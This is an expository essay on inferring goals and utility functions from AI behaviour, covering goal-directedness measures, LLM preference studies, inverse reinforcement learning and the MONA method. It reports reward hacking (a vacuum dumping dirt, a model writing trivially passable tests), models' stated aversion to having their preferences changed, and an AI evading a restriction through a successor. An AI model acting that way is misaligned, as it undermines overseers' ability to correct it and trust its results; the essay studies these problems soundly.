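We can learn which utility function training has produced by watching the trained system only if we limit the functions we consider. Without a limit, a good fit is not evidence, because an indicator utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, fits any behaviour. The main proposal is to require the utility function to be simpler than the behaviour it explains.

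### When a goal is shorter than a rule

Suppose a machine observes a light that is green or red at each step, and after each observation it either presses a button or doesn't. We could write its policy as a table with one entry for every sequence of up to 20 observations. There are 2 sequences of one observation, 4 of two, and so on up to 2²⁰ of twenty, so the table has 2²¹ − 2 entries of one bit each, about two million bits. The rule "Press when the light is green" determines every entry and takes 29 characters, or 232 bits at 8 bits per character.

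Few tables have such a short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ descriptions shorter than n bits, so fewer than one table in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the table itself. Saying that a machine's policy is simple therefore rules out almost every policy it could have had.

That isn't yet a claim about goals, because this machine's indicator function is about as short as its rule. A utility function explains more than the rule only when a short goal leads to complicated behaviour.

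*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The twitching robot fails the test because its indicator function has to list every random twitch.

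A description's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-word name for the robot's list, the list's indicator function would be short too. General-purpose programming languages limit this problem because a translator for any of them can be written in any other, so changing languages adds at most the length of the translator. That addition matters little when two descriptions differ by millions of bits, but it can change which one is shorter when they differ by a few hundred.

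A planning agent is also a program, so if any program can be a rule, one possible rule is the planner with the goal written into it. The goal-based description can then be shorter than the shortest rule by at most about the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour. Orseau and his co-authors consider penalising rules for computing time as well as length. But this comparison doesn't penalise agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the utility function twice. Some such correction is reasonable, but the factor of two is arbitrary.

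### Comparing an agent with a device

Their test compares two hypotheses by Bayes's rule. A device maps recent inputs to an action, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and works out how probable each hypothesis makes the whole record of actions. If these probabilities are M_a for the agent hypothesis and M_d for the device hypothesis, then

P(agent) = M_a / (M_a + M_d).

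Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 combinations and about 280 trillion possible deterministic rules. The agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_a, so lower is better.

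| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed targets on the way, if goals may change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Changed targets on the way, if goals are fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

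For the straight run, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of the agent hypothesis. The evidence can also favour the alternative, as it does when the triangle runs in circles, because none of the four goals is an indicator function.

The result depends heavily on what each hypothesis allows. The test clearly classifies the triangle that changes targets as an agent if goals may change, and as a device if they may not. It selects the better of two explanations, even if both are poor. For example, it gives random movement a 92% probability of being a device, although assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either hypothesis.

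### Measuring the evidence for a goal

Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) adopts this view and calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After training, a system may run a fixed policy and receive no rewards, but we can still use the reward it had during training to predict what it does.

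In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A soft-optimal mouse chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows, the probability that it moves towards the cheese approaches 1.

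Say the real mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The model predicts this best when it also gives that move a probability of 0.9, which requires

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.9, so β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The average base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is then

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.

Predicting by a coin toss would give −1. The goal therefore improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits, which is the mouse's score. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always gets it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

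A mouse that goes the wrong way 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, with a negative β, because avoiding cheese so reliably is unlikely to be an accident. Doubling every utility halves the best β and should leave the score unchanged, as it does, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Ten separate choices like the first mouse's would give 5.3 bits, so longer tasks can provide more evidence.

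When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If that class includes functions of the mouse's own movements, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with the indicator function. They therefore recommend leaving the system's actions out of the utility function. A mouse that follows a random list of moves will head for the cheese about half the time, so it scores about 0 if utility depends only on the cheese. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. They also warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

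An experiment on a small grid shows how the choice of the class of utility functions affects the result. The agent had to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the best score over all the utility functions they considered stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

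### Cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples vary the case of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, the mouse behaves just like one wandering about. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse turns, every policy achieves the goal of reaching the black hole.

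If utility depends only on the final result, the score in all these cases is 0 bits, because the goal gives no reason to expect one move over another. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but they think the black hole example depends on how we set up the model. They add that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so every behaviour there ties for the most goal-directed. This is true, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. Watching a mouse in a grid without cheese gives us no evidence about whether it likes cheese, so the test needs a grid that contains some.

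The objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want cheese it could only eat tomorrow. If the grid only ever contains cheddar, the goals "get cheddar" and "get cheese" predict the same moves and receive the same score, however long we watch.

We can separate these two goals by offering the mouse some brie. Each such test leaves other goals that fit the behaviour equally well, though, and nobody can run every test. Someone who only wants to bait traps with cheddar doesn't need to. But an AI system may later face situations unlike any of its tests, and its behaviour there could depend on distinctions nobody tested. MacDermott and colleagues accept a version of this point. Their measure covers only the situations in which people observe the system, and they suggest that a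 true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after the situation changes.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to see the other. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Methods from game theory help only if we assume a good deal about how the mice reason. This is a serious limitation when studying AI systems that deal with people and each other.

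Researchers could try to avoid these problems by looking inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. The experiment is weak evidence about other methods, because goals are particularly hard to identify from raw weights.

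They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and they accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Both tests fit that description. The scores still aren't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the situations will calculate the same score, and the resulting predictions can turn out wrong.

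### Choices between described outcomes

Most tests on language models ask the model to choose between two described outcomes. The experimenter fixes the outcomes in advance, as economists do in revealed-preference tests, so the choices could turn out inconsistent, and finding them consistent is informative. With seven outcomes there are 21 pairs and about two million possible patterns of majority choices. Only 5,040 of these, or one in 416, fit a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this standard to seven moral principles. The weaker form of the standard requires the model to agree with the ranking at least half the time on every pair.

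Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and 23 language models. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated the question with the options swapped. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the formula

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

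where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so 1,000 numbers have to account for all of them.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a system that tossed a coin for each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

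Later studies support part of this picture. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' choices between portfolios and found transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning their preference between two options could depend on which other options were available.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer circular preferences on a set of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models strongly favoured the option in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, it was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. The paper gives more weight to the results for all the models, because a position bias is also incoherent. Including these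 models is reasonable for judging consistency, but a model that always picks the first option gives no evidence about how it ranks outcomes.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. If they are, and the noise is the same for every outcome, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The paper tested this prediction on several models and datasets and rejected the single-ranking hypothesis in nearly all cases.

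This result doesn't quite refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, because the formula gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose B always has utility 1, C always has utility 0, and A's utility averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The formula then predicts that A is preferred to B 69% of the time, B to C every time, and A to C only 84% of the time. These predictions violate the condition even though the average utilities form a single ranking.

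The assumed noise therefore affects the conclusion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and errors together, and for games its errors include a tendency to repeat moves and a limit on how far ahead the language model plans. This is more realistic, but a more flexible error model also makes it easier to attribute the utility function's failures to error, so the two need to be tested together on choices that weren't used to fit them.

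Developers also ask language models to judge what a user would want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether different questions about the same person gave compatible answers. If a model judges that somebody would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that they would be equally happy with the first item or with the second plus $10. The answers were inconsistent enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These are judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

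### What forced choices leave out

Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But they require the model to answer "A" or "B", so it has to pick one even if it has no preference.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much the answer options affect a model's apparent preferences by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued all lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, the models chose one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

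The ranking of countries may therefore be only a way of breaking ties. A person who considers two charities equally good may still always name the one that comes first alphabetically, but that doesn't mean they would give up ten lives in one country to save one in another. A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either, since developers train models to give acceptable answers to such questions. If a deployed system had to choose, the forced answers might still predict its choice. The choice of question matters less for the finding that models have few circular preferences, though a fixed way of breaking ties could produce that consistency too.

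### From stated choices to action

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed greatly, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their goals. But these findings are based on answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

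Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. They first fitted a utility function to the choices of seven models, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models, which did not see this promise, compared work written for a top-third outcome with work written for a bottom-third one.

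Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preferences made no detectable difference. The models could have done better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund did have some effect on their work. When the cause was clearly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

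Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence of motivation in other contexts. Their experiment supports this for the kind of incentive they used, but a model might respond more strongly if it could bring about the outcome directly. In the experiment, it could only improve its chances in a competition, and it may not have believed the competition was real.

Another way to test for goals is to give a system one and see whether it uses all its abilities to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

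(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate heights when that was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's skill should let it reach 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75. A model that estimates heights poorly can therefore still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

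Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

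Everitt and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short. A utility function that rewarded both tall towers and few measurements might then fit its behaviour well. To confirm that, we would have to check whether the same trade-off predicts what the model does in other tasks.

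In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as we would expect if it was pursuing the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

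The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. It seems likely that the model had learned that keys are usually worth having, although we could also explain the behaviour by adding a preference for keys to its utility function, which seems less likely. Testing the model on grids where keys are harmful would help to decide between these explanations.

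Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the network's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps with one of the problems Rajcic and Søgaard raise, because a wrong move can come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is. It doesn't settle the question of granularity, since a map that marks the goal doesn't show why the model is going there.

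### Systematic and random errors

If a capable system has the wrong goal, we would expect its failures to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by running models many times on the same task and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the average result, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. Suppose the right answer is 0. A system that always answers 2 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, while one that answers 2 or −2 with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first system has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1.

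Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy.

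Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited. A chess player who is determined to win may still make a different mistake each time in a difficult position, so varied errors can come from a lack of skill as easily as from a lack of goals. Incoherence can also rise while total error falls, if bias falls faster than variance.

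Averaging several answers reduces the variance but not the bias. If an error consists of a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is 75%. Averaging six independent answers reduces the variance to 0.5 and the incoherence to 33%. A system that can check and correct its work may reduce its incoherence similarly, although many actions in the world can't be repeated and averaged.

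The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. They worry that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore offer little reassurance to people whose main concern is that developers will reward the wrong thing.

A system can behave consistently in each context and still have no single goal across them. For example, training might change how a language model behaves in one kind of conversation but not in others. A utility function fitted to the first kind would then fail to predict the model's behaviour in the others. Testing the function on held-out questions won't reveal this if all the questions come from the same questionnaire.

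## Whether the rational-agent framing makes alignment easier

If people and machines both maximise a utility function, aligning a machine means finding out which function people maximise and then building a machine that maximises the same one. On this view, a machine's goals are separate from its competence, and a more capable machine is better at getting people what they want.

Designers already work this way on small tasks, because an objective is often easier to state than the steps that achieve it. But objectives can also be hard to state. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up earns the most by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even putting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward function if the robot sees only camera images, and most real tasks need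 far more complex ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to spare designers from specifying a reward function by hand. It infers one from what people do, and a machine then maximises it. Copying people's behaviour directly would be simpler, but a machine that does so can't do better than the people it copies, and habits learned in one building may fail in another where the same goal would still make sense.

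### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell began *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) by working out every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. There are usually many. For example, suppose somebody can sit in a library or a café, and always walks to the café and stays there. If reward depends only on the room, this behaviour is optimal whenever the café's reward is at least as high as the library's. Rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for the library fit, and so do 0 and −100. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

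Ng and Russell deal with this by choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the café gets 1 and the library gets −1. This excludes the zero reward, but the person may like libraries almost as much as cafés. The −1 comes from the rule for choosing a reward, and nothing the person did supports it.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the person's preferences. Watching the person in other environments removes some of the rest. For example, closing the coffee counter would show whether they came for the coffee or the chairs.

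Occasional mistakes can help too, because they reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose Dana goes to the gym in the evening with probability e^v / (e^v + 1), where v is the advantage of going over staying at home, calculated as the difference in tonight's reward plus the discount factor γ times the difference in tomorrow's. If γ is 0.9 and she goes 70% of the time, v is about 0.85. Going might raise tonight's reward by 0.85 and leave tomorrow's unchanged, or it might lower tonight's reward by 0.5 and raise tomorrow's by 1.5. If γ fell to 0.5, she would still go 70% of the time in the first case, but 56% in the second. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that observing this kind of noisy agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify its reward up to a constant.

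### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These methods assume that people pursue their rewards well, apart from random slips. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is their actual policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows that policy completely.

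Suppose we know that Dana will watch television every weekday evening and go to the gym every Saturday. At least five kinds of pair fit:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine that believed this would do for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but weak-willed | Fitness is good | Help her get to the gym |
| The same planner, but it reverses the sign of every reward | Fitness is bad | Keep her away from the gym |
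| Perfect | 1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Protect her routine |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 for whatever Dana does, 0 for anything else | Make her do anything else |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three degenerate. The perfect planner's reward is again the indicator utility function, which here is a candidate for what Dana really wants.

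All five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. Asking Dana doesn't show which pair is correct, because her answers are behaviour too. If she says she wishes she had gone to the gym, the perverse planner can account for that remark as easily as for her watching television. Any reward function fits any person when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces that person's policy.

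Guessing wrong could lead to a large loss. If a machine has to press one of two buttons for Dana, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to her, and has no idea which is better, either choice could leave her 2 worse off than the best one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other method does better. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a general theorem of this kind: whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

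### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. "It wants to win at Go" can be simpler than a long list of moves, so we might expect the sensible account of Dana to be the simplest too.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits Dana's behaviour, a short routine can run the planner on the reward to get her policy, then build a degenerate pair from that policy, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy". If the routine is 500 bits long and the original pair is a million, the degenerate pair is at most 1,000,500. The same is true when the original is the shortest pair that fits, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the theory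 that Dana dislikes fitness and is bad at avoiding it is about as simple as the theory that she likes fitness and is bad at achieving it.

Like all such comparisons, the result requires a reasonable programming language. The sensible pair could be ten bits simpler than its rivals and still count as "about as simple". The usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so ten bits would give odds of about a thousand to one. But a gap that small might reverse in another reasonable language, so it is a poor reason to be confident that Dana likes fitness.

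Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair also depends on judgements that people don't share. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented Allais's choices, people disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This part of the case relies on examples, because nobody can measure the length of a sensible pair without first defining "sensible".

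Their remedy is to add assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people's calm remarks about a past choice usually reflect what they wanted. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who made a mistake. A language model could learn many of them from human writing, which is full of complaints about other people's errors. Its designers would still have to assume that those complaints are a good guide to what people want, even though they often conflict.

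### The model of human error

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We have to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem remains wide open.

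The difficulty matters most when a machine is supposed to outperform people. A program that perfectly predicts a club player's chess moves will play no better than the club player. To play better while pursuing the same aim, it needs a model of which moves are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". It determines which parts of a person's behaviour the machine should keep and which to discard.

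Predicting human behaviour more accurately does not produce a better model of human error. Two models can predict the same chess moves and disagree about which were blunders. We can settle that disagreement because the rules of chess define winning, but nobody has written such rules for designing a city or running a company. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to maximise for them.

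Christiano considers the approach particularly promising, partly because researchers can build useful systems with it now. He accepts that it works in narrow domains such as driving, where a simple error model is good enough.

Most current methods use a very simple model of human choice called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people, like the soft-optimal mouse, usually make the better choice but sometimes make a worse one, and that they do so less often when β is higher. Direct Preference Optimization makes the same assumption about people who compare two answers.

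This model handles random slips well but repeated ones badly. If Dana skips the gym 80% of the time, then with β = 1 she must value an evening of television 1.39 more than an evening at the gym. Another year of observations would only make this estimate more certain. But suppose she also signs a contract, a month ahead, that fines her for every session she misses. A model that includes a bias towards the present can explain both choices. Suppose going to the gym is worth −1 to her on the evening itself and 1.5 afterwards, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. On the evening, going is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so she stays at home. A month earlier, both amounts lie in the future, so going is worth −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, and she signs.

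Researchers have built models that infer such a bias together with a person's preferences. The results still don't show whether Dana is mistaken in the evening or when she signs contracts. We could say that she is weak-willed in the evening, or that when she signs contracts she underestimates how tired she will be. Most people would favour the choice she made in the contract, and a machine would need some reason to do the same.

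A longer list of biases makes the model more accurate but may still omit important ones. Machines could learn the biases from data, but then Mindermann and Armstrong's problem recurs, because the data don't rule out the theory that people are trying to make themselves miserable.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes abandoning the goal of matching a machine to people's preferences. It objects to four ideas that often occur together: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must do so, that an aligned machine satisfies its user's preferences, and that a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

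Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first idea for reasons beyond human error. They argue that people often have no settled preference until they have to choose, and then construct one from reasons and values. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad may ask whether leaving would be disloyal or brave, and assigning a number to each option leaves those reasons out. Some values may also not be comparable, as with the egg and the album. They suggest models that allow for this, such as utilities with several components or utilities that cover a range.

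They propose that the machine follow standards suited to its social role. An AI assistant should do what a good assistant does, and the people it affects should negotiate what that means. Different systems would follow different standards, much as doctors and accountants do.

A defender of preferences could answer that this only moves the inference problem. A good assistant still has to know what its user currently wants, and that is as hard for an assistant to infer as for a maximiser when the user has weak willpower. The standards also come from human judgements, which are as variable and biased as the choices they would replace. Negotiation might not end in agreement. Any standard that a machine follows in every situation is also a policy, so an indicator utility function can represent it.

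The last reply is correct but doesn't help the defender much, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept that such a function exists. They disagree about where designers should look for it. The other replies are stronger, but they don't account for how much less a machine needs to know to fill a role. A tax adviser needs to know a client's income and the law, but not whether the client would lead a better life with less money. This advantage shrinks as the role widens. A general-purpose assistant that runs somebody's affairs for years will meet many situations that existing standards barely cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis, which fairly describes how far the proposal has got.

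### Installing a function in a machine

Even someone who had the right function would still have to get a machine to maximise it. The usual plan is to capture what people want in a loss function, which measures the errors that training reduces, then train the AI on it until it cares only about that objective. Turner argues, in a blog post summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. We can see why from ordinary teaching. A piano teacher's praise may produce a fine pianist who doesn't care about praise, even if the praise never fully specified what good playing is.

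Another problem with writing down the utility function is choosing its input. For example, a machine might be meant to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. If its utility depends on what its cameras see, it loses utility whenever it looks away from the paperclips, even to make more of them. If its utility depends instead on its internal model of the world, the designers have to know how that model represents paperclips, and the function may stop working when the machine learns a better representation.

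Designers can let the machine learn its utility function from examples, so that the function develops along with its picture of the world. But this makes the machine's competence harder to separate from its goals. Suppose all available plans are equally good, and the learned function rates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A machine that picks the highest-rated of ten plans will overrate it by about 1.5 on average, and one that picks from a million will overrate its choice by about 4.9. The better the machine is at searching, the more its choice depends on errors in the function. Learning from the results can correct these errors afterwards, unless the plan was irreversible.

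### Preferences about actions

Both problems look worse if the machine has preferences about the state of the whole world. A designer could instead aim for preferences about the machine's own actions or about only a small part of the world. Chess programs already have the second kind of limit. They play far better than any person, but they choose only among legal moves, so hacking the tournament's computer is never one of their options.

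An agent with preferences about its actions can be built using an agent that has no such preferences. For example, suppose trading program A chooses trades only by their profit. A second program could score 1 for making the trade A would make if that trade is legal, and 1 for making no trade if it isn't. It would match A's profits except when A would break the law. If A had to choose between an illegal trade worth $9 and a legal one worth $5, it would choose the illegal one, so the second program would make no trade and miss the $5. A better rule would be to make the most profitable legal trade, but the second program would then need its own way of finding good trades.

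This method puts the indicator utility function to practical use, because A is a program that people can build and run. Training A and then its law-abiding imitator might cost roughly twice as much as training A alone. The method can't make training A itself safe, so it is of little use if A could do serious harm before the imitator exists.

Defenders expect customers to want such systems. An employer who trusted an assistant's values might still not trust its calculations about when lying would be justified, and a company doesn't want its software to take risks with its accounts. Critics answer that results are much easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. If training keeps rewarding results that a fixed rule makes harder to achieve, it also rewards any way of getting around the rule.

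An AI that will not kill anybody itself might get around that restriction by building another AI, since it has no obvious reason to give its successor the same restriction, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to pass that aim on. Some preferences avoid this weakness without being only about final results. An AI that wants Dana to end up in control of her life might lock her up, gather as much power as it can and hand everything over at the end. An AI that wants her to remain in control throughout would reject that plan, and would also refuse to build a successor that would lock her up. Nobody has shown how to train such a preference reliably, or how to tell whether training has succeeded.

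### Rewarding one step at a time

The best-tested method in this family is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed in *MONA* (2025). The group included Rohin Shah, whose indicator function started much of this debate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to increase only

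r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still make long-term plans, but it learns only those whose steps look good to the overseer.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for testing the problem thoroughly. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For example, if a program has to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The model scored well on its own tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. MONA used the same reward rules and differed only in that the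 reward for passing the tests did not affect how the model learned to write them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones.

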